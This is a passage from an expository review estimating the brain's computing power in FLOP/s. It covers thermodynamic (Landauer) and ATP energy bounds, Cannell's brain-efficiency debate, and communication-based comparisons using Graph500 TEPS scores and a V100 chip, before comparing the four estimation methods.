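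Resetting a memory cell releases heat because of the second law of thermodynamics. A cell that may hold either 0 or 1 has twice as many possible physical states as one that certainly holds 0, so resetting it to 0 halves the number. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of possible states, so the cell loses entropy. The total entropy of the cell and its surroundings can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the cell loses, which they do by absorbing heat. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy. It determines how much energy must go into the surroundings to raise their entropy by a given amount.

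Most physicists accept the principle, and in 2012 Bérut and colleagues tested it on a single microscopic particle that could sit in either of two wells. The simple formula applies only when the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the surroundings have a single temperature, as David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020). Physicists have derived a general version, in which the minimum is kT multiplied by the drop in entropy.

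### How many bits 20 watts can erase

The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin. Riedel argues that this is the right temperature to use even on a cold day, because the brain has to get rid of its heat through the blood and skull. The calculation is then short:

1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 3.0e-21 joules per bit

20 ÷ 3.0e-21 = 7e21 bits per second

This limit counts all of the brain's energy, including what it uses to maintain its cells. Carlsmith cites loose estimates that 40% goes to tasks other than signalling, but excluding that share would lower the limit only to 4e21. Mental effort also adds little to the total. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports that a review of brain-scan studies by Jamadar's laboratory found that a brain working on a task uses just 5% more energy than a resting one.

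*Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) gives a higher limit of 1.6e22 erasures per second. Sandberg also started from 20 watts, and he gave the minimum energy to erase a bit at body temperature as 1.3e-21 joules. That equals kT times 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, but the formula uses the natural logarithm, 0.693. He seems to have used the wrong logarithm, which makes his limit 2.3 times too high.

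The error also affects a comparison Sandberg draws from the limit. With 1e11 neurons and 8,000 synapses on each, the corrected limit allows about 8 million erasures per synapse per second. A Hodgkin-Huxley model of one small piece of a neuron takes 1.2 million FLOP/s. A synapse that did as much computation as this model would reach the limit by erasing about seven bits per FLOP (Sandberg's own figures give about 17). His conclusion that synapses are fairly efficient computers follows only if a synapse does as much computation as its simulation, and he pointed out that Izhikevich's much simpler model might be enough.

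### From erased bits to FLOP/s

Converting the limit on erased bits into a limit on FLOP/s requires an estimate of how many bits each FLOP erases. In an ordinary digital computer, a FLOP takes in two n-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least n bits unless the program saves an input. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore do at most 9e20 8-bit FLOP/s. Real circuits also erase bits at intermediate steps. Hänninen and colleagues estimated in 2011 that the most efficient current multiplier design erases 8n² bits, or 512 for an 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 1e19 FLOP/s.

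But these figures set an upper bound on the brain's computational power only if the brain works by operations like FLOPs. Carlsmith extends his bridge comparison to illustrate this. If every brick needs a pound of mortar and the old bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds of mortar, then 100,000 bricks are enough for a new bridge, provided the old one is made of brick rather than steel.

Under two further assumptions, 7e21 erasures per second implies an upper bound of 7e21 FLOP/s. The first is that the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average. The second is that a computer needs no more than one FLOP to reproduce what matters about that operation.

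Neither assumption is a law of physics. Collisions between gas molecules in a sealed box are reversible in principle, so they erase no information, yet simulating them takes a great deal of arithmetic. The philosopher of physics David Wallace gave Carlsmith an example from mathematics. Finding the two prime factors of a large number can take an enormous amount of computation, but multiplying the factors recovers the original number, so the task itself doesn't require erasing any bits.

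The brain may also erase far fewer bits than its energy would allow. Sandberg describes work by Monteforte and Wolf, who calculated that a network of very simple model neurons loses roughly one bit of information about its earlier state per spike. At one spike per second from each of 1e11 neurons, that is 1e11 bits per second, which would need only 3e-10 watts at the Landauer minimum. A model of the brain that used 1e15 FLOP/s would then do 10,000 FLOPs for every bit lost. Real neurons presumably lose more information inside the cell than these model neurons do, but the example shows that the number of FLOPs per erased bit could be well above one while total FLOP/s stayed far below 7e21, because the brain uses so much more energy per erased bit than the minimum.

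### Whether a brain could avoid erasing bits

Reversible computing is an attempt to build computers that escape Landauer's limit. An operation is logically reversible if its output determines its input. Adding 58 and 23 becomes reversible if the computer keeps the 23 along with the 81, because subtraction then recovers the 58. Programmers can in principle write any computation this way, but the saved numbers fill up memory, and clearing them would erase bits after all. The usual solution is to run the program forwards, copy the answer, and run the program backwards until the memory is clear. According to Riedel, a method that Charles Bennett published in 1989 makes a program at worst two or three times slower.

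The experts disagreed about whether this saves energy. Wolpert thinks it doesn't, because a reusable computer has to erase its old input before taking a new one. Riedel replies that in most interesting computations the intermediate results take up far more memory than the input and output, so erasing only the input and output takes comparatively little energy. Riedel's point seems stronger for the brain. If each of the two million optic nerve fibres carried 100 bits per second, erasing everything the eyes sent would require less than a trillionth of a watt.

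Riedel nonetheless expects the brain to erase a great many bits. To dodge a flying rock, a person has to turn the light from trillions of photons into a choice between left and right, which means discarding nearly all the information about the photons. Human-written software also erases bits constantly. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, similarly expects about one erasure per operation in any computing system, because there are few complicated things one can do with a single bit before discarding it. Paul Christiano was less sure that erasing is the natural default. He suggested that brains might have relied on reversible mechanisms from the start if evolution had found useful ones early.

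The stronger argument is that nobody has built a useful computer that produces almost no waste heat. A program that erases nothing saves no energy if the machine wastes it in other ways, so the physical process must also be close to thermodynamically reversible, meaning that it produces almost no waste heat. A V100 uses 3e-12 joules per FLOP, about a billion times the Landauer minimum at room temperature. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), Frank, a specialist in reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, said that the closest existing examples are rudimentary devices such as simple oscillators, and that a changeover could take decades even after researchers solve the fundamental problems.

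The brain looks like a poor candidate for such a machine. It is warm, its parts are large, and it has to amplify its signals above the noise, which produces heat. Many of its signals depend on chemicals that spread by diffusion, which always increases entropy. A typical cortical spike uses about 2.4e9 ATP molecules, each of which releases around 25 kT of energy, so the spike dissipates some 6e10 kT. Wolpert pointed out that all this machinery sends a single bit down an axon.

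Some biological processes are much more efficient. A study Wolpert worked on found that protein assembly in cells comes within a factor of 10 to 100 of the Landauer minimum. Frank could imagine chemical reactions near equilibrium, or slow changes in synapses, that do useful work using less than kT per step. There is no good evidence for or against such processes in cognition. Frank thought it reasonable to assume, as a first approximation, that they would add little to the computation a simulation needs.

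### What the bound rules out

Kaplan called the calculation a very reasonable loose upper bound and thought the true number was almost certainly many orders of magnitude lower. He compared it to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. The brain could approach the limit only if a huge amount of hidden computation took place inside its neurons. That seemed implausible to him because neurons are similar across species, including simple animals that have very few of them.

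Riedel also accepted the step from erasures to FLOP/s, provided that a digital computer can simulate the brain's kind of computation without much extra work. He would be shocked if it couldn't. Wolpert approved of the calculation as a first pass that might appear in a popular science journal, but not in a physics journal. A rigorous version would have to account for the brain's constant flow of new input, its several temperatures and the correlations between distant bits. Frank accepted the limit on erasures but declined to guess what it meant for FLOP/s. Both he and Riedel thought that simple logic operations might be a better unit than FLOPs, since they correspond more directly to erased bits.

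Carlsmith mostly defers to these experts and thinks matching the brain is very unlikely to take more than 7e21 FLOP/s. He expects that 1e21, and even 1e20, would be more than enough. He also notes that the hardware argument hardly uses Landauer's principle. If the brain gets less than one FLOP's worth of work from each 0.69 kT because its parts are inefficient, then 0.69 kT has no special significance, since one could make the same argument with a larger amount of energy.

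The bound is seven million times his central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, so it is too high to settle most of the disagreements between the other methods. Even the estimate of 2e21 FLOP/s from the deep network imitating a rat neuron falls below it, although that estimate exceeds the 8-bit version of the bound, 9e20. The bound does count against any claim that the brain's tasks need the most detailed levels in the 2008 roadmap, which start at 1e25.

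The bound can also test more exotic proposals. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, a speculative 2026 paper, cites an estimate that protein fibres may process 1e13 operations per second in each neuron through a quantum effect. For 86 billion neurons, that is 8.6e23 operations per second. If each operation erased one bit, the brain would need more than 2,500 watts. A defender could reply that quantum operations are reversible, but would then have to explain how a warm brain prevents waste heat that engineers can't avoid.

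### Tighter bounds from what neurons actually use

The bound is much lower if it is based on the energy that the brain's parts use instead of the physical minimum. Most of the brain's machinery uses at least one molecule of ATP at a time, which yields about 1e-19 joules. The brain's 20 watts could therefore supply at most 2e20 molecules per second. Lennie's figures for the cortex, which he estimates uses 44% of the brain's energy, imply about 1.3e20 molecules per second for the whole brain. If the brain needs at least one molecule to do the work of a FLOP, 2e20 FLOP/s is enough to match it. Christiano was very confident that it needs at least ten, which lowers the bound to 2e19 FLOP/s.

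Merkle used a much larger unit in 1989. Many axons have an insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and a spike jumps from one gap to the next. Merkle treated each gap and the insulated stretch beside it as a small electrical store (a capacitor) with a capacitance C of 9e-13 farads, which each passing spike discharges and the cell then recharges. The effective voltage V is about 0.11 volts, so the energy is:

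½CV² = ½ × 9e-13 × 0.11² = 5e-15 joules per jump

Merkle took the brain's power as 25 watts and reduced it to 10, because much of it does no useful computing. Dividing 10 watts by 5e-15 joules per jump gives 2e15 jumps per second. He thought this was a useful upper bound, because thicker fibres and fibres without insulation use more energy.

He then converted jumps into synapse operations. A person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds, and a signal takes about a millisecond to cross a synapse, so it can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. He guessed that the signal travels about 100 millimetres, which gives one synapse per millimetre, or one per jump. This is the weakest step, because he treated the largest possible number of synapses as the actual number and followed a single path, whereas a spike spreads through many branches to thousands of synapses at once.

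The physicist Karlheinz Meier based his calculation, which Sandberg heard at a seminar, on the energy used at synapses. Meier assumed that a spike uses 1e-10 joules and that each transmission at a synapse uses 1e-14 joules, the energy from about 1e5 ATP molecules. With 1e11 neurons firing once a second and 1e15 synapses each receiving one signal a second, spikes and synapses would use 10 watts each. If all 20 watts went to synapses, the brain could manage 2e15 transmissions per second, the same number as Merkle's.

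*Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) separates the energy neurons use to compute from the energy they use to send signals. An earlier version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, attributes 3.5 watts to long-distance communication in the cortex and only 0.1 watts to computation. At the Landauer minimum, 0.1 watts would allow 3.4e19 erasures per second, about 200 times fewer than 20 watts would.

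That result depends heavily on what counts as computation. Levy and Calvert count transmitter release at synapses as communication, although most mechanistic estimates treat the synapse as the main site of computation. Including all 3.6 watts raises the limit to 1.2e21. The first draft of their audit, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), had different figures, with 0.2 watts for computation and a ratio of just over 20.

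Chips also use far more energy to move data than to compute with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a 2026 paper, cites figures of about 2e-14 joules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3e-9 joules for fetching them from memory, or 64,000 times as much.

| Basic operation | Joules each | Watts available | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing a bit, whole brain | 3.0e-21 | 20 | 7e21 |
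| Using one ATP molecule | 1e-19 | 20 | 2e20 |
| Erasing a bit, Levy and Calvert's computation only | 3.0e-21 | 0.1 | 3.4e19 |
| Using ten ATP molecules | 1e-18 | 20 | 2e19 |
| One transmission at a synapse (Meier) | 1e-14 | 20 | 2e15 |
| One jump between gaps (Merkle) | 5e-15 | 10 | 2e15 |

Only the first row is a limit set by physics alone. The others depend on a choice of which events in the brain count as computing. Physics allows a neuron to do something useful with less energy than a jump along an axon takes, for example when a single protein changes shape. Merkle's and Meier's figures also limit only the number of signals, not the arithmetic needed to reproduce each one. At Carlsmith's upper allowance of 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse, 2e15 transmissions per second would require 2e17 FLOP/s. This calculation is the mechanistic method, with energy used to check how many events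 there can be.

Levy and Calvert also found that a neuron gets about 1e8 times fewer bits from each joule than the physical ideal. Dividing 3.4e19 by 1e8 leaves roughly 3e11 bits per second for the cortex. This figure does not limit FLOP/s, because in their analysis a neuron combines 2,000 to 2,500 synaptic transmissions each time it fires. *Brain activity and cognition* also reports a large gap in blowflies, which use around 5e-14 joules for each bit of visual information, or 17 million times the Landauer minimum. The paper equates this energy with 1e4 ATP molecules, but that many would release only about 1e-15 joules, so the gap may be closer to a factor of 300,000.

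Much of this accounting is still rough. *Information Thermodynamics*, a 2024 review, criticizes the great majority of neuron models for ignoring energy, as though neurons could process information without using any.

### Is the brain close to the limit?

Unlike Levy and Calvert, Ma and Guo (2026) conclude in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* that the brain is highly energy-efficient. They model groups of neurons as spheres and estimate that the brain performs up to 6.24e18 FLOP/s, the same figure as in the 2025 neuromorphic estimate. They calculate that this much computation needs at least 2.37 watts, while the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication. The brain would then be 79% efficient, compared with roughly 0.000001% in Levy and Calvert's analysis.

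The 2.37 watts appears to come from Ma and Guo's FLOP/s estimate. Multiplying 6.24e18 by 128 bits, the size of two 64-bit numbers, and by about 3.0e-21 joules gives that result. If the brain's true figure were 1e15 FLOP/s, the same calculation would make it about 0.01% efficient. Ma and Guo treat the high efficiency as support for their estimate, but the calculation gives a high efficiency only because it starts from that high estimate. Nothing in the brain seems to use 128-bit inputs, since a synapse stores fewer than five bits.

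Jacob Cannell made a more careful argument that the brain is efficient in a long 2022 essay. He was partly answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone and had said that the brain uses about a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. A large gap would leave room for AI hardware far better than the brain. In a summary included in the 2023 discussion *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Cannell claims that the brain is near the best that a practical 10-watt computer can do.

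Cannell first argues that kT ln 2 is too little energy for a reliable bit. Heat can push a bit over an energy barrier E with a probability of about e^(−E/kT). If E is only kT ln 2, that probability is one half, and the bit is useless. He therefore allows about 1.6e-19 joules per bit, 54 times the Landauer minimum, which lowers the probability to less than 1e-16. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives a similar figure, tens of kT per bit, for ambitious but realistic future electronics. At 40 kT per bit, the brain's 20 watts would be enough for 1.2e20 erasures per second.

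He then applies this to the brain's wiring. He estimates the total length of axons and dendrites at 1e9 metres, or 1e18 nanometres, and assumes that each nanometre uses about 1e-19 joules to pass on a bit. At 10 bits per second, the wiring needs at least a watt.

He calculates that synapses need a similar amount of energy. He treats each one as a device that uses a stream of charged particles to multiply a signal by a weight with 8-bit precision. Random variation in the number of particles grows with the square root of that number, so telling 256 levels apart takes about 256², or 65,536, particles. At 1.6e-20 joules per particle, each multiplication takes about 1e-15 joules, so 1e14 to 1e15 multiplications per second take 0.1 to 1 watt. Together, the two minimums are at least a tenth of the 10 watts he assumes for the brain.

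The result depends heavily on the 8-bit figure. With the 4.6 bits measured in rat synapses, the same formula gives only about 600 particles, and the minimum energy falls by a factor of more than 100. Cannell responds that learning needs extra precision because a synapse has to add up many small, noisy changes over time. Artificial networks do need this extra precision, but whether synapses do is an open question.

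One participant in the prize discussion asked how a synapse could be near the limit when it releases about 10,000 transmitter molecules for a single spike and then has to pump them all back. Cannell replied that a synapse acts as a memory, a multiplier and an amplifier at once, and needs many particles to do this precisely. The questioner was not satisfied, since the reply doesn't show that the job requires so many molecules.

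*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 reply by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, disputes Cannell's physics. It argues that a bit may need a high energy barrier to be reliable, but that no physical law requires a computer to lose all of that energy when it erases the bit. Moving a bit also requires no minimum energy. The reply puts the minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers below 0.32 electronvolts, or 5e-20 joules, about 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure.

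In comments on that reply, Cannell said that he had meant only conventional computers, which lose this energy in practice, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. With that qualification, the two positions are mostly compatible, since DaemonicSigil is describing what physics allows and Cannell what engineers know how to build. Another participant in the prize discussion doubted that the dispute matters much for AI, because the electricity for a machine that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would still cost less per hour than a minimum-wage worker.

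The higher Cannell sets the minimum energy of an operation, the more efficient the brain looks, but the fewer operations it can perform per second on the same power. If a synaptic multiplication needs 1e-15 joules, 20 watts can power at most 2e16 of them per second. But this limit, like Merkle's, holds only if Cannell is right about what a synapse computes.

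## Estimating from communication inside the brain

The communication method assumes that a good designer balances a system's capacity to move data with its capacity to compute, since too little of either leaves some of the other unused. If evolution struck a similar balance in the brain, the amount of information that moves between the brain's parts would be a clue to how much those parts compute.

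Communication also looks easier to measure than computation. Neurons send nearly all their long-distance signals as spikes, and one can estimate how much information a spike carries without knowing what the receiving neuron does with it. Carlsmith describes two ways to convert an estimate of the brain's communication into FLOP/s. AI Impacts used the ratio of computation to communication in supercomputers, and Paul Christiano compared the brain with a single chip.

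### Traversed edges per second

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by links, called edges. Traversed edges per second, or TEPS, measures how fast a computer follows the edges of a large graph. Graph500, a ranking of supercomputers that began in 2010, tests this with breadth-first search. The program builds a random graph with about 16 edges per vertex and picks 64 starting points. From each one it visits all the neighbouring vertices, then their neighbours, and so on, recording how it reached each vertex. The score is the number of edges divided by the time taken. The search involves almost no arithmetic, so the computer spends most of its time fetching data from unpredictable places in memory and passing messages between processors.

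The record in November 2025 was 4.1e14 TEPS. NVIDIA set it with 8,192 of its H100 chips on a graph of 35 trillion edges, so one search took less than a tenth of a second.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* applies the measure to the brain by treating neurons as vertices, synapses as edges, and each spike through a synapse as one traversal:

1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18e14 to 6.4e14 TEPS

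When AI Impacts made this estimate, the best computer it listed, IBM's Sequoia, scored 2.3e13, near the bottom of the brain's range. The 2025 record is in the upper part of the range.

By AI Impacts' count, each neuron in the brain has 3,600 to 6,400 connections, incoming and outgoing, while a vertex in the benchmark has 32. AI Impacts didn't think this difference mattered much, because ten linked vertices with ten links each can represent one vertex with about ninety. The number of edges matters more, and the benchmark has now reached the brain's scale. In mid-2025, Fugaku searched a graph with about 1.4e14 edges, which is within the usual range for the brain's synapses. SPEC's *854.graph500_s*, the documentation for a newer version of the benchmark, cites a study in which graphs of this type modelled the structure of real networks well.

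It is less clear that following an edge is as much work as delivering a spike. AI Impacts worried that a spike might carry more information, though one of its authors expected the difference to be less than a factor of two. The scoring rules cause a bigger problem. A clever search program stops checking a vertex's edges once it finds one that leads back to a visited vertex, but the score still counts the edges it skipped. Tianhe-HNU, an entry on the Graph500 list, scored 1.8e12 TEPS with 64 Intel processor cores. To follow every edge counted in that score, each core would have had to follow 14 edges per clock cycle, at about 2.1 billion cycles per second.

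A brain simulation can't skip spikes in this way, because each one changes the voltage of the neuron that receives it. At its highest firing rate, the human-scale simulation by Lu and colleagues delivered about 1.2e13 spikes per second (4.8e13 synapses × 30 spikes ÷ a slowdown of 119). That is about 1/34 of the record TEPS score, which NVIDIA set with fewer, though probably faster, chips. So a computer that matches the brain in TEPS may still be far too slow to simulate the brain's spikes.

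### A ratio from eight supercomputers

To convert TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared both scores for eight top supercomputers. The ratio was fairly steady, at 1 to 2 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. The mean was 1.7 billion, or about 590 FLOP/s per TEPS. If the brain has the same ratio, its range of 0.18e14 to 6.4e14 TEPS corresponds to about 1e16 to 4e17 FLOP/s.

The FLOP/s estimate from communication isn't independent of the mechanistic method, because the brain's TEPS figure is the number of synapses multiplied by the average firing rate. An error in either input would affect both methods equally. AI Impacts describes communication as a relatively independent complement to estimates based on computation, which is reasonable if the aim is to find out how fast a machine must move data to keep up with a brain.

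The communication method's only new information is the ratio, which plays the same role as FLOPs per spike in the mechanistic method. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike through a synapse, based on what synapses do. The communication method uses 590, based on how engineers built eight computers. With Carlsmith's 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second, the ratio gives 6e15 to 6e17 FLOP/s. The top of his own range is lower only because he allows fewer FLOPs per spike.

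### The ratio in newer machines

If the ratio reflects a general principle of good design, it should be roughly the same in newer computers. The table combines scores from Graph500 with FLOP/s from TOP500, which ranks supercomputers by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic. Fugaku's 4.42e17 FLOP/s comes from TOP500 (2026), and the figures for the American machines Frontier and Aurora come from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). TOP500 also lists NVIDIA's Eos, and TOP500 (2025) lists MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. The cluster that set the TEPS record has no TOP500 score here, so its FLOP/s figure is based on the assumption that each of its H100 chips is as fast as the H100s in Eos.

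| Machine | TEPS | FLOP/s | FLOP/s per TEPS | Resulting FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' eight machines | Various | Various | 590 | 1e16 to 4e17 |
| Record H100 cluster | 4.1e14 | 3.0e17 (estimated) | 730 | 1e16 to 5e17 |
| Fugaku | 2.0e14 | 4.4e17 | 2,200 | 4e16 to 1e18 |
| Eos | 3.9e13 | 1.2e17 | 3,100 | 6e16 to 2e18 |
| MareNostrum 5 | 1.6e13 | 1.8e17 | 11,000 | 2e17 to 7e18 |
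| Aurora | 6.9e13 | 1.0e18 | 15,000 | 3e17 to 9e18 |
| Frontier | 3.0e13 | 1.4e18 | 46,000 | 8e17 to 3e19 |

Frontier's ratio is 78 times the one AI Impacts used. Aurora's is somewhat too high because its Graph500 run used only part of the machine. With the brain's TEPS unchanged, the estimate now ranges from 1e16 to 3e19 FLOP/s, depending on which computer one thinks the brain resembles.

Small machines widen the range further. The 64 cores of Tianhe-HNU can do at most about 2e12 FLOP/s, or close to one FLOP/s per TEPS, which would put the brain at 2e13 to 7e14 FLOP/s. This comparison is less fair because the graph Tianhe-HNU was tested on had only 67 million vertices and fit on a single machine.

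The ratio can change even for a single computer. An announcement on ACN Newswire (2022) gave Fugaku's score as 102,955 billion TEPS. A later Graph500 list gave 138,867 billion, and by mid-2025 the score had reached 204,068 billion, on slightly fewer processors. Fugaku's TOP500 score stayed the same, so the ratio fell from 4,300 to 2,200 with no improvement in the hardware. TEPS per chip varied even more across systems built from H100s, from about 3.5 billion in MareNostrum 5 to 12 billion in Eos and 50 billion in the record run.

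A poor score may just mean that nobody has tuned the program, which is a reason to count only the best scores. The record cluster's ratio of 730 is close to AI Impacts' 590, which seems to support that figure. But better software could lower the ratio again, and a cluster that tops a ranking after careful tuning is not obviously a better model for the brain than a machine that scientists use for many kinds of work.

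The original eight computers may also have had similar ratios partly because many large computers of the period shared a design. For instance, five of IBM's Blue Gene/Q systems from 2012 are still on the Graph500 list with identical scores. If several of the eight had closely related designs, their ratios would agree whether or not good design requires that ratio.

The ratio also depends on numerical precision. In a test that allows much of the work to be done with fewer than 64 bits, Fugaku performs 2.0e18 FLOP/s, which raises its ratio from 2,200 to 9,800 and the top of the brain's estimated range to 6e18 FLOP/s. AI chips gain even more speed from low precision.

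Like TEPS, the HPCG benchmark measures how well a computer moves data. It solves large systems of equations in a way that leaves processors waiting for memory. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) gives Frontier a score 2.5 times as high as Aurora's, although Aurora's TEPS score is 2.3 times as high as Frontier's. A computer can be good at one pattern of communication and poor at another, and nobody knows which benchmark is closest to the brain's pattern.

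In ordinary large machines the ratio will probably keep rising, as arithmetic continues to outpace data movement.

### Comparing the brain with one chip

Christiano first estimates how much information a spike carries. If a neuron fires about once a second and the timing matters to the nearest millisecond, each spike can occur at one of 1,000 possible moments, so it carries about 10 bits. At that rate, 1e11 neurons send 1e12 bits per second, or roughly 1e11 bytes. Christiano uses 1e11 bytes per second for short-distance communication, in which each neuron can reach about 1e7 neighbours, and 1e9 for communication across the brain. Carlsmith did not check either figure.

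A V100 chip reads its memory at about 1e12 bytes per second and exchanges data with other chips at 3e11. It therefore moves data 10 times as fast as the brain at short range and 300 times as fast at long range. Christiano suggests that if two computers are similar in one respect, our best guess is that they are also similar in a respect we know nothing about. Carlsmith compares this to judging two cooks by their cheesecake crusts. If the crusts are equally good, the fillings probably are too. On this reasoning, the brain has no more computing power than a V100, or at most 1e14 FLOP/s.

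Carlsmith also compares memory and power use, which makes the conclusion much less clear. The last column below scales the V100's 1e14 FLOP/s in proportion to each quantity, counting one byte per synapse.

| Quantity compared | V100 | Brain | Proportional FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance communication | 3e11 bytes/s | 1e9 bytes/s | 3e11 |
| Power use | 300 W | 20 W | 7e12 |
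| Short-distance communication | 1e12 bytes/s | 1e11 bytes/s | 1e13 |
| Memory | 3e10 bytes | 1e14 to 1e15 bytes | 3e17 to 3e18 |

These answers differ by up to a factor of ten million. Comparing power use is an especially poor guide because it requires assuming that the brain computes no more per watt than the chip does.

The short-distance row also compares two different kinds of traffic. A V100 mostly reads stored numbers, such as synaptic weights, from memory, whereas in the brain the weight is already at the synapse and only the spike has to travel. If each spike through a synapse counted as reading a one-byte weight, the brain's 1e13 to 1e15 spikes per second would amount to the same number of bytes per second. That would be 10 to 1,000 times the V100's rate, and the same proportional reasoning would give 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The result therefore depends on whether a weight that stays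 in place counts as communication, and once again counting spikes through synapses gives the higher estimate.

Carlsmith suggests improving this method with what economists call a production function, a formula for how much performance a system gains from a little more communication or a little more computation. Suppose someone claims that the brain does 1e20 FLOP/s but moves only 1e11 bytes per second between neighbouring neurons. If the formula showed that such a brain would have worked better with more axons and less computing, natural selection would have tended to favour that change, so the claim would look less likely. The formula might also show that a machine with better communication could match the brain with fewer FLOP/s.

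Nobody has worked out such a formula for brains. The best balance between communication and computation varies from task to task, and evolution faced different constraints from chip designers, who can buy faster links and whose chips don't have to grow from a single cell or repair themselves. Levy and Calvert found that the cortex spends 35 times as much energy on communication as on computation. This may mean that the brain's balance is unlike a computer's, though that depends on what they count as computation. Carlsmith puts little weight on any of these estimates.

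### Why narrow channels don't limit computation

A simpler argument, which doesn't use the ratios, is that a system with little information going in and out can't be doing much computing. At 10 bits per spike and one spike per second, a neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses receives 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and sends only about 10.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, the retina researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, estimates that a whole person's behaviour carries a surprisingly similar amount of information, about 10 bits per second. A fast typist hits about ten keys per second, and each letter adds only about one bit because English text is so predictable. The senses take in roughly 1e9 bits per second, so almost none of that information shows up in what a person does. Zheng and Meister find this puzzling because it is hard to see why a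 brain would need so many neurons to produce so little.

A forum discussion titled *Human thought runs at just 10 bits per second, say Caltech scientists* includes the objection that people choose whole phrases rather than single words. If anything, this lowers the estimated rate, because ending a story with a stock phrase is one choice from perhaps a few hundred, which is only 8 or 9 bits, and the phrase takes a couple of seconds to say. A better objection is that counting keystrokes leaves out much of what the brain controls, including the muscles that keep the typist upright and guide each finger to its key. Counting these as well could raise the total output considerably.

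Even if 10 bits per second is exactly right, it doesn't limit how much computing happens between input and output. RSA-240, a 240-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge, takes about 800 bits to write down, and so do its two prime factors together. When Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored it in 2019, the job took about 900 core-years. One processor core running at full speed would have needed 900 years, producing less than one bit of the answer per year. At about 2 billion clock cycles per second, that is about 6e19 cycles, or 7e16 for each bit of input.

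Factoring is an extreme case, because cryptographers chose the problem for its difficulty. Language models are a more ordinary case. DeepSeekMath-V2 does about 7.4e10 FLOPs for each token. A token is a choice from about 130,000 options, so it carries at most 17 bits, and the model does more than 4 billion FLOPs for every bit it outputs. High communication doesn't imply high computation either, since a fibre-optic cable carries an enormous number of bits and does no arithmetic on them.

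The argument would work with one more premise, a limit on how many operations the brain does for each bit a neuron receives. Suppose a neuron needs at most one FLOP per incoming bit. Then 1e11 neurons receiving 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second would need at most 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s. With 100 FLOPs per bit, the limit would be 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s.

Such a limit is plausible for neurons, which have to respond within milliseconds, but setting it requires knowing what happens inside them. The networks that imitate a rat's pyramidal cell give some idea of the uncertainty. At the highest input rates in that study, about 16,000 spikes per second, the cell receives 160,000 bits per second. The branched model by Spieler and colleagues uses about 160 FLOPs for each of those bits, and the original deep network uses about 125,000.

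## Comparing and combining the four estimates

The results of the four methods run from 1e12 to 7e21 FLOP/s, but many of them don't contradict each other. If 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, then 1e20 is enough too, so two estimates of a sufficient amount can both be right however far apart they are. The lowest one that survives criticism is the most informative. An upper bound of 7e21 is also compatible with any smaller figure. The communication estimates are analogies, and they give the brain's FLOP/s only if the brain resembles a computer in one more respect.

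| Estimate | FLOP/s | Kind of claim | Input that moves it most | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic: spikes through synapses, simple neurons | 1e13 to 1e17 | Sufficient budget | Counting spikes or time steps | Either way, more likely too high |
| Mechanistic: a network imitating each neuron | 2e18 to 2e21 | Sufficient budget | Design of the network | Too high |
| Functional: edge and motion detection in the retina | 1e12 to 1e15 | Sufficient budget, for part of the retina's job | Measure used to scale up | Too low |
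| Functional: predicting the retina's spikes | 1e16 to 1e20 | Sufficient budget | Number of cells sharing a network | Too high |
| Functional: image classifier | 1e13 to 3e17 | Close to an analogy | Extra computation needed to see as well as a person | Unknown |
| Energy limit: erasing bits | 7e21 | Upper bound | Smallest useful operation | Far too high |
| Energy limit: one ATP molecule per FLOP | 2e20 | Upper bound | Smallest useful operation | Too high |
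| Communication: TEPS | 1e16 to 3e19 | Analogy | Computer chosen for comparison | Unknown |
| Communication: one V100 chip | Up to 1e14 | Analogy | Quantity compared | Unknown |

### How much the agreement is worth

Apart from the two upper bounds and the networks that imitate single neurons, every estimate in the table includes some values between 1e13 and 1e17. This overlap is weak evidence that the estimates converge. The edge-detection estimates stop at 1e15 and the spike-prediction ones begin at 1e16, so no single value lies in all the ranges. The overlap could also easily arise by chance, since a range three powers of ten wide, placed at random between 1e12 and 1e21, would overlap 1e13 to 1e17 about five times in six.

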